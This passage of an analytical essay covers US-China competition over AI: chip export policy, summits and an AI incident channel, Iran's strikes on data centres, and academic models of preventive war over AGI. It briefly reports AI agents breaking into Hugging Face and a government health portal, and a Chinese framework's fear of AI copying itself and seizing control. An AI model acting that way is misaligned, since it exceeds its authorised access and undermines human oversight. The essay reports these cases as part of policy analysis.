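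Americans also disagreed about what R1 meant for the chip controls. Some thought it proved that the controls had failed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that month that R1 was roughly in line with the steady fall in AI costs, and that the controls mattered more than ever because the next models would need millions of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money, which supports Amodei's view that chips were holding DeepSeek back. But the company had trained its models largely on chips that Nvidia sold to China legally before the Commerce Department tightened the rules in 2023, so R1 was a poor test of the controls.

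In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which says the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It compares this to the space race and lists more than 90 measures, including faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations, exports of American AI to allies and better enforcement of the chip controls. It also says developers poorly understand how their most advanced systems work, and recommends research on interpreting and controlling them. The plan presents the possibility of losing control of AI mostly as a practical obstacle to using it in defence.

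According to the plan, the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. These benefits are much smaller than those Aschenbrenner described. A country that came second in such a race would be poorer and weaker than it had hoped, but it would still have its nuclear deterrent. It would have little reason to start a war over the result.

That November Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, described in the order as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order required the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, train AI models on the data and build AI agents that could test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to show that the platform could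 work on one of them. The order itself provided no money. A year earlier a congressional commission had called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. The Genesis order used the same comparison, but for a programme to use AI in science.

### Selling chips to a rival

Trump inherited the October 2022 controls and a newer Biden rule that would have limited computing power country by country. His Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the newer rule. The table compares what officials said about AI in 2025 with what the government did about Nvidia's sales to China.

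| Date | Language | Action |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Officials warn that China could use Nvidia's H20 chip in supercomputers | The government requires a licence for the H20, which halts sales |
| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan calls AI a race for global dominance | Nine days earlier, Nvidia says the government will license the H20 after all |
| August 2025 | Trump's AI adviser says that predictions of a sudden leap to superintelligence were wrong | Nvidia agrees to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the H20 in China |
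| November–December 2025 | The Genesis order invokes the Manhattan Project | Two weeks later, Trump allows sales of the H200 in return for 25% |

The last of these decisions was the largest. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the rules. On the Commerce Department's measure of computing power, the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 and more than three times the department's 2022 limit. In January 2026 the department issued a rule that required independent testing of the chips and capped China's purchases at half the volume sold in the United States. Even so, China could now buy chips that the original controls were meant to keep from it.

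Officials gave commercial reasons for selling H20 chips to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and that the H20 sales were part of a trade deal in which China would resume sales of magnets. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued in August that the leading companies' models were still performing at similar levels and that none had pulled ahead by improving itself. If he was right, selling a rival some good chips would slightly reduce the United States' lead and earn it money and influence.

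These sales are hard to reconcile with a belief that AI will soon give one country a decisive strategic advantage. In the bargaining model, a government that thought such a shift likely would give up a great deal to prevent it, and 25% of Nvidia's revenue would be poor compensation for bringing it closer. Either the officials who approved the sales thought the shift unlikely or distant, or they thought China would soon make equivalent chips anyway. Sacks said openly that he did not expect a sudden leap. The administration was divided, so other officials may have been more worried and lost the argument. But the decisions to sell are better evidence of what the government as a whole believed than its comparisons with the Manhattan Project, because the sales required it to give up something of value.

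### How the Chinese government sees the contest

Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for self-reliance in chips and basic software, and for research directed strongly towards applications. In July, three days after the White House published its plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In August the State Council published a plan called "AI Plus", which set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

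These targets measure the spread of AI through the economy, which fits Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's finding that AGI is not a national priority for China. Some evidence points the other way. In April 2023 the Politburo said the country should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI of the ChatGPT kind. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said AGI was only a beginning and the final goal was superintelligence. Stokes also found AGI rising on the government's list of priorities. A Chinese leader who read only what American companies and politicians say would similarly overestimate how far AGI guided American policy in 2025.

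Chinese officials have their own fears about AI. In 2024 the government's standards committee said in a safety framework that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. At an event in Paris in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, expressed regret that relations between China and the United States were getting worse as the science advanced, which made it harder to manage the risks together. The government also worries about depending on American chips. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the H20 chip contained hidden means of tracking or disabling it. Nvidia denied the claims, and officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

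This reluctance to buy is some of the best evidence of what Chinese leaders expect. A government that thought the next two or three years would decide the balance of power would want every chip it could get, whoever made it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that in November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China had placed few orders for the H200 because it was trying to build its own supply, which he thought was many years behind. Building a domestic supply instead of buying the H200 looks like a plan for a long contest. However, Chinese companies were also renting American chips in other countries, so they wanted more computing power than Chinese factories could supply.

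China has retaliated mainly through its near-monopoly on refining rare earths, metals used in motors, missiles and electronics. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven of them, and foreign carmakers soon ran short of magnets. In September the United States extended its export blacklists to subsidiaries of the listed companies. Ten days later China announced far wider controls, which covered even some products made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. At the end of October he and Xi met in South Korea and suspended the new measures for a year.

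Each side responded to the other's actions with stronger ones, as in a security dilemma, but they reached a truce within weeks. Both governments could measure the damage to their own economies and reverse their measures. The dispute was also only partly about AI, since China imposed the first rare-earth controls in response to US tariffs.

### Iran's strikes on data centres

Iran, which has no leading AI company, carried out the only military attacks on large commercial data centres in this period. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second attack on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third Amazon data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from fighting the fires. Banks and other businesses in the region lost online services,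 and Amazon advised customers to move their work to data centres elsewhere.

Iran's Fars news agency said that the attack in Bahrain was meant to establish what role such centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence activities. The Revolutionary Guards later threatened a list of American technology companies, which they accused of helping to find targets for assassination. In April an Iranian military spokesman threatened to retaliate against the AI campus that OpenAI and its partners were building in Abu Dhabi if the United States bombed Iranian power stations.

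AI was part of these stated motives only as a tool that Iran said its enemies were already using against it. Iranian officials did not claim to be stopping anyone from building more advanced AI or preventing a system from escaping control. The centres the drones hit also provided general cloud services, and Iran attacked airports, ports and energy plants in the same countries. Stated motives can be false, but Iran's choice of targets supports the conclusion that these were wartime attacks on infrastructure.

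The strikes are still relevant to proposals to stop an AI project by force. Hendrycks and colleagues had argued that no defence could protect a data centre from hypersonic missiles. In the event, drones were enough to put one out of service. Amazon's advice to its customers also shows why such an attack might achieve little, since a company with many data centres can continue its work at another.

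According to press reports, an AI-generated intelligence error nearly led to the interception of a Chinese ship. The danger came from people misusing AI by relying on its output, not from fear of AI.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to work towards what Chinese officials call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the results of that summit and the next one in September. But the dispute over chips continued, and on 4 June China's commerce ministry complained about an American move to close loopholes in its chip controls (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026).

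Over the summer, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia said that another OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He warned that if democracies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead, and argued that democracies should therefore make that lead as large as possible.

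In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, reports asking people in Washington how large America's lead over China would have to be. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that no lead will ever feel large enough, because Americans keep finding new reasons to think China is catching up. Chinese models have stayed months behind American ones, so people point instead to China's electricity, data or engineers. Qian finds most of these advantages exaggerated. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the chips to turn that power into useful computing. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

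If Qian is right, the fear persists whatever the evidence, so it could be a separate cause of policy. But Qian also says that China's main constraint is its shortage of advanced chips, which is partly due to American controls. The anxiety that Qian criticises therefore helps maintain the American lead that makes it look excessive. China's being months behind does not settle Amodei's worry either, because that depends on how much a few months would matter if AI began to speed up its own development. Sacks had answered that question confidently in 2025, but by September 2026 the head of a leading laboratory was treating it as urgent.

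Xi came to Washington later that month. American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails on the technology. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls these talks the two countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden's officials had held one with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, Bessent said before the summit that the risks under discussion included uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. At the White House, Xi said that the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026).

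The summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical. Only the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. It also promises the next exchange by November, while the Chinese one promises it in November.

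Neither announcement defines an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious one must be before they told the other side. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also interviewed by VOA, expected the governments to concentrate on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

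An incident channel could reduce one of the dangers of 1983, that one government would misread another's intentions. If a runaway AI system attacked a foreign country's networks, the government there might assume the attack was ordered unless it was warned otherwise. It would have to believe the warning, though, and a government that had deliberately launched a cyberattack could also blame a runaway agent.

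On 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said Americans should have "no illusions" about their differences with China, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Six days later, as Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. Anyone supplying a data centre anywhere now needs a licence if the centre will give a Chinese-owned company more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote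 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion" and accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* reports. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. One option was to let China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled later that month. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero advised against reimposing controls on rare earths because she thought doing so would destroy the trade truce. She described Trump as Xi's best hope of stopping further American restrictions.

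Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The report does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or chips. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. This would go beyond Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account contains no specific limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

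Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what they would be or when negotiators would work on them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that two days before the summit, the public still did not know who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. It is therefore unclear whether the exchange promised for November was more than a conversation between the two presidents.

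At the same news conference Trump said that the United States was leading in AI, with China second, and that "whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). He wanted to sell China only older chips, but conceded that China would make its own if he sold it none. Earlier that week he had suggested that China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones had replaced them (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

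The Egyptian news site El Balad, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that in late November the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers called for international rules on the military use of AI and for continued talks on export controls. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines for printing advanced chips. The Dutch minister opposed an American bill that would tighten restrictions on selling such equipment to China. Huang Jing, a scholar in Shanghai, thought managing the risks had become urgent because armed forces were already using AI in their operations.

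### What opened the talks and what limited them

The record fits the idea that the two governments came together because they feared losing control of AI, but agreed on little because they also feared each other. The channel came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and Bessent named runaway agents as one of its subjects. Explaining why he and Xi wanted guardrails, Trump said that superintelligence "may be too super". This was politically difficult for him to say because he had spent much of the year opposing restrictions, although by November he was also under pressure over technology outages at home.

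However, the sequence of events is weaker evidence than it looks. The two governments had held AI talks in 2024, before any such incident, and they were already improving relations when Trump visited Beijing in May. Trump also wanted diplomatic successes, particularly after his party lost both houses of Congress in November. The two presidents would probably have discussed AI anyway. The summer's incidents more likely affected what they discussed, since the earlier talks had not focused on a channel for reporting dangerous incidents.

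There is good evidence that rivalry limited the results. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, said the modest outcome in September might already be close to the most the relationship could support. The United States was ahead, and China was near enough to believe it could catch up. Triolo expected the channel's survival to depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A useful warning about a model might reveal capabilities that a competitor would want to know about.

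Bessent acted on both fears. He was the main American spokesman for the dialogue, and the Commerce Department said that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council had directed its new chip rule. After returning from Shenzhen, he praised the agreement on military AI and argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of it, including cyberattacks.

But the chip rule also had domestic causes. Days before it appeared, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Members of Congress were demanding tougher controls, and Bessent had publicly criticised Lutnick's department for acting too slowly, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access*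 (2026). *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes the department as rushing to appear strict. Chen Hong, a Chinese scholar quoted by Global Times, also blamed political pressure and rivalry between departments. Fear of Chinese AI was the rule's justification and the reason its supporters wanted it, but the scandal probably explains why it came out that week.

Trump had other reasons to avoid binding commitments. In Shenzhen he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but he rejected any "globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). He had long argued that regulation would hold back American companies as well as help China. He might therefore have refused strict limits even if China had been much further behind.

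Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing quoted by Global Times, thought the United States wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. The Soviet Union had objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds. China could accept the dialogue and the channel because they did not require it to stop catching up or accept American chip controls. An agreement that slowed the most advanced projects would have to settle what happened to the American lead, and neither government has publicly proposed how to do so.

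## Analyses of whether states would attack over AI

No evidence has emerged that the United States or China has bombed or sabotaged the other's AI projects, so analysts have to judge whether either might do so from theory and older technologies. Political scientists and AI researchers have been studying the question since late 2024, mostly starting from the commitment problem. Some consider war unlikely, while others see a strong rational case for it. They disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do and what leaders will believe about it.

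### The conditions for an attack

Burdette and Demelash's RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, addresses the question most directly. It began as a 2025 working paper under a different title. The working paper compared motives for preventive war, while the RAND version compares motives for preventive attacks, which could include a single raid that does not lead to war. The conclusion is otherwise the same. After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash find that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

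The study has four main variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in issue 430 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*. Three resemble terms in the bargaining model based on Fearon's 1995 article: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, and what it would cost. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, where conflict includes excessive demands from the rival once it is stronger. The bargaining model assumes that a stronger state will use its strength. In practice, a government may trust some states not to, which is one reason that Americans who feared Japanese computers in the 1980s did not consider attacking Japan.

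According to the study, the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that falls behind can hope to catch up. In the worst case, leaders believe both that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and that they can stop it by force without starting a general war. They might then "roll the iron dice". A leader who held only the first belief would be frightened but have no good way to act. The need for both beliefs helps explain how the overall risk could be low.

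The bargaining model suggests why a state with a monopoly on AGI might be more willing to attack. Suppose that this state has a 90% chance of winning a war now, but only a 50% chance if its rival also builds AGI, and that fighting would lose it only 0.02 of the stake. With the other figures unchanged, war is worth 0.88 to the monopolist, and peace is worth 0.64 if the rival is certain to build AGI. The monopolist therefore gains by attacking if it puts the rival's chance of success above about 33%, compared with 61% in the original example. It would also have better grounds for its estimate, because it would know from its own work that AGI can be built.

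But the monopolist's low costs are an assumption. If the rival has nuclear weapons and AGI cannot neutralise them, the cost might be 0.4, and war would be worth 0.5, less than peace. The idea that monopolists usually attack is also weakened by the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s, which Truman let lapse without attacking, although his planners doubted that atomic bombing would win a war. Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria fit the idea better. Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons by then, and it was attacking much weaker states that had none.

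Another RAND author makes a related distinction in a paper whose abstract an Argentine military faculty has reposted under the title *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*. The author asks how leaders would respond if a rival seemed about to win the race, and how they would respond if they had won it and others challenged their dominance. Most arguments about war over AI concern the first case, in which the state that is behind has to decide whether to attack.

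### Whether a race gives the rival a reason to attack

Katzke and Futerman examine two assumptions behind the American case for racing. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are reasonably rational, put their survival first, and understand what superintelligence could do. They argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should expect China to see an American project as a threat to its existence, and perhaps to attack the project. They do not claim that either assumption is true.

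They find three ways in which the United States could race without running this risk, but none is much help to people who want to race. China might not understand how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing either. The United States might keep its project secret, but that is hard with something so large. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would have to be close and the United States might lose. The last possibility is a particular problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because the healthy American lead he wanted would also convince China that it could not win.

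The threat of nuclear retaliation weakens this argument, because a government that puts survival first should fear an American nuclear strike as much as American superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman reply that an attacker might expect to keep the fighting limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and that it would be weighing uncertain retaliation against a permanent loss of security. They add that a non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely because it seems less likely to provoke full retaliation. Their case therefore depends on the attacker believing that a limited strike would remove the American lead, but Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think a limited strike would not be enough.

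The Manhattan Trap (Katzke and Futerman) and the RAND study (Burdette and Demelash) disagree less than they seem to. The Manhattan Trap describes what would follow if leaders held certain beliefs, and the RAND study also finds the danger greatest when leaders hold them. The risk could be low overall and still be high in that case. As of late 2026, China's leaders were focused on spreading AI through the economy and were in no hurry to buy the American chips on offer, which suggests that they did not hold those beliefs strongly.

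Delaney is more worried. He applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and concludes that a war over AI is more likely than he used to think, though he does not say how likely. He argues that treaties usually hold because other countries can cut off trade or military cooperation with a state that breaks its word. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore these penalties, so its earlier promises would be worth very little. Delaney stresses that a rival's superintelligence would be acceptable, even attractive, if the rival could guarantee to share the wealth and leave other countries alone. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise think that preventive war is especially plausible if the leading state will not or cannot make such a guarantee.

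The reader of Delaney's essay who put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10% also expected governments to be sceptical of the idea, and so to see no justification for war. Another reader expected even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that grew without people noticing, much as armed forces gradually adopted computers. Delaney seems less sure of a decisive advantage in his article with Wildeford, where they doubt that a country with superintelligence would dominate the world. His warning holds only if governments believe in such an advantage early enough to act, and the second reader's comparison with computers is a good reason to think they might not.

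### Whether AGI would cancel nuclear deterrence

Delaney's argument rests on Fearon's theory, but Fearon does not accept its premise about AI. In his essay in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. To end it, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that reliably destroyed a rival's arsenal or a defence that reliably stopped every missile. Nobody could test such a complicated operation in realistic conditions, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. A state could have an enormous economic and conventional military lead and still be unable to invade a nuclear-armed rival safely. Fearon worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons,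 or to turn societies against themselves.

His strongest point is that a disarming strike cannot be fully tested. Even if a superintelligent system designed one that would work, a president would have to risk several cities on the system's prediction that it would. This argument does not assume any limit on how intelligent AI can become.

Fearon's argument is about conquest, however, and leaders may fear other losses. In the bargaining model, a state that fears nuclear war cannot easily threaten one over a trade dispute or an island. A rival with AGI could make a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. The RAND study counts the expectation of excessive demands as a reason for preventive attack, but such demands are a much weaker reason for bombing a nuclear power than the prospect of national destruction.

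Karl Mueller, in the same collection, focuses on what leaders think AGI can do rather than on its actual capabilities. A first strike may be technically impossible, but a government that believes its rival is about to acquire the means for one could still attack to prevent it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, warns in the collection that such a government might feel an overwhelming need to strike first. Both arguments are compatible with Fearon's account of decoys and submarines, but that account is reassuring only if leaders accept it too. Governments have misjudged far simpler questions about a rival's strength, as they did with the missile gap and Iraq's weapons.

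*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which Matthew Rendall wrote with Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung in October 2026, answers Fearon similarly, arguing that unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to fire in a crisis. The article also describes a danger unrelated to future dominance. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could each conclude that they were stronger. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. Both could then choose war expecting to win. Better information might prevent such a war but would not solve a commitment problem.

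Rendall and his co-authors also give reasons to be less afraid. Brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production, and spies may steal whatever gives the leader its advantage. AGI might ease scarcity, monitor arms control agreements and help states make binding promises, which would reduce the commitment problem. They also do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence. Most of these reasons depend on AI advancing gradually, and would lose force if AI began to improve itself fast enough for outsiders to notice. Rendall and his co-authors think the current role of AI coding agents in building AI may be an early stage of such self-improvement. A rival can more easily wait and see if it expects this process to take a long time.

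Another reason not to attack a data centre in peacetime is that it would mean starting a war with a nuclear power. If China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, much of that deterrent would be gone, and data centres might look like ordinary military targets, as Amazon's did to Iran in 2026. Several of the attacks on nuclear sites since the 1940s took place during wider wars. A war over Taiwan could also cut off the supply of advanced chips and so change the balance in AI, even if neither side began it for that reason. Estimates of the chance that a state will start a war over AI don't include the risk of AI facilities being attacked in a war that began for other reasons.

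### Whether speed makes war less likely

Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when nobody knows how close anyone is to building it. In the opening essay of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that governments in this "pre-AGI zone" could easily misread each other's abilities and intentions, although they have ways to manage the risk. In her view, a faster and more open race could therefore be safer, because it would give states common expectations sooner. She also thinks AGI could serve as "cognitive infrastructure" that helps governments predict events and avoid misunderstandings.

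Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger, because companies competing to be first are already cutting corners on safety and security, and the consequences get worse as AI systems become more capable. He forecast in 2025 that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and that it would make it much easier to carry out cyberattacks and produce biological weapons. He and Kreps disagree about whether states moving quickly would also be open with each other. A government that believes it is close to winning has good reason to hide what it knows, so the combination of speed and openness that Kreps recommends is hard to achieve.

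Her argument depends on how much a faster race raises the yearly risk of war. If that risk is small to begin with, halving the uncertain period lowers the total risk only if the yearly risk less than doubles. With invented figures of a 2% chance of war each year and an uncertain period of ten years, the total chance is about 18%. Halving the period reduces this to about 10% if the yearly risk stays the same, but if the faster race triples the yearly risk to 6%, the total rises to about 27%.

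It might more than double, since Burdette and Demelash find that leaders are more likely to attack when they expect rapid change. Powell's version of the bargaining model supports the same conclusion, because small shifts in power over ten years may never make war worthwhile, while the same total shift in a single year could. Kreps is mainly concerned with mistakes about the present balance of power, and her critics with expectations, correct or not, about the future balance. Rapid change could reduce the problem Kreps describes while worsening the one her critics raise.

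Openness has mixed effects too. Delaney thinks that common knowledge about AI capabilities would probably make war less likely, but warns that a country might discover that its rival was further ahead than it had feared. The end of the missile gap scare reassured the Americans but exposed Soviet weakness a few months before Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba.

### Models of the race

Several papers model these arguments as games between two countries. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI. Without knowing the other's choice, each country chooses between a baseline effort and an accelerated one that neglects safety and produces a riskier AGI. The winner receives a positive payoff, and so does the loser, because it can adopt the winner's AGI.

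The main result is that countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. A simplified version of the game with invented numbers shows why. In this version, A is 10, B is 4, and two countries that make the same choice are equally likely to win. A country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance of winning. If the winner accelerated, its AGI does harm H to both countries. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

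| Its choice | If the rival does not accelerate | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7 | 5.2 − 0.8H |
| Accelerate | 8.8 − 0.8H | 7 − H |

If H is below 2.25, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both accelerate and both end up with less than the 7 they would get from joint restraint. If H is between 2.25 and 9, each country prefers the baseline as long as the other chooses it too. With H at 5, for example, accelerating alone is worth 4.8, which is less than 7. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will also accelerate, since accelerating is then worth 2 and the baseline only 1.2. Katzke and Futerman call this kind of situation a trust dilemma and think a race to superintelligence would be one. If H is above 9, neither country accelerates. The models thus differ mostly in how much harm they assume leaders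 expect from a race.

The difference affects policy because states in a trust dilemma need only convince each other that they are holding back, while those in a prisoner's dilemma must also change the rewards for cheating. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could provide that assurance, since a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, by contrast, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in general in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so similar and so closely connected that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. They propose instead a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance by giving it distinct hardware or watermarks. The evidence so far supports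 Vaynman and Volpe, because companies train their most advanced models for commercial use in the same kind of data centre that serves their customers. But a cartel that separated military from civilian systems would not help much if the feared breakthrough came from a commercial laboratory.

Abraham and colleagues' game has no option to attack. The possibility of war appears only as one of the downsides of acceleration. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the loser still gains from AGI, which removes the main motive for a preventive attack, the fear that losing would be a disaster. If the loser's payoff, B, were a large negative number, the loser would want to stop the winner almost regardless of the consequences.

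*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does include attacks in its games. In the simplest one, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. The result gets worse when Root adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI, repeated play and the chance to strike first. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because the prospect of future retaliation usually helps players cooperate. A plausible explanation is that the threat of retaliation deters less if one player might soon have a weapon that ends the game.

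Root finds a way to avoid conflict only when he adds risks that both countries share and that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that does not do what its makers intended. These risks could make it worthwhile to cooperate against proliferation. In his games, fear of the rival leads to sabotage, while fear of the technology can lead to cooperation. The games usefully illustrate how the two fears work, but they are not evidence of how strong either fear is, because the modeller chooses the payoffs. A modeller who assumes that AGI produces wonder weapons will find it hard to get a peaceful result.

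### The risk of convincing leaders

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from the RAND study that if attacks depend on beliefs, warning governments how powerful AI may become could make attacks more likely. The alternative is to say little and hope that powerful machines create stability when they arrive. He writes that most people would find it crazy to keep governments uninformed, but that the study shows a risk in informing them. He thinks the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether national leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI will transform the world.

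That goes further than the study does. A leader could be fully convinced and still see that an attack would fail or do more harm than good. Conviction matters most for leaders who already think an attack would work.

In the bargaining model, honest advice can be as dangerous as threat inflation. If the evidence indicates that the rival's chance of success is above the threshold for attack, telling the president so leads to war. If the chance is higher than the president expected but still below the threshold, the president has no reason to attack and may become more willing to support safety research and talks.

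Keeping quiet about AI also has dangers. Leaders who know little about AI may learn about it from a salesman or during a crisis, when they have no time to hear the counterarguments. They would also have little reason to set up channels for reporting incidents or to protect laboratories from theft. No one can inform only one government. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A speech meant to win money from Congress may persuade Chinese leaders that the United States expects to dominate China.

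The content of the advice leaders receive may therefore matter more than the amount. Fearon's reasons for doubting a disarming strike are as relevant to a worried president as forecasts of rapid progress. Advisers who present only the forecasts omit half of what a decision to attack depends on, according to the RAND study. The effect of warnings about loss of control is harder to predict. They could make a leader want to slow the race, but a leader as certain of catastrophe as Yudkowsky might be more willing to bomb a foreign laboratory.

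### Reassuring the rival

Patell and Guest want the United States to reduce other countries' fear by credibly committing not to threaten its adversaries' survival ("trampling", in their terms), even if AI gave it the power to do so. They argue that this would serve the United States' own interests, because a war with a near-equal would be terrible for it even if it won. They also point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win.

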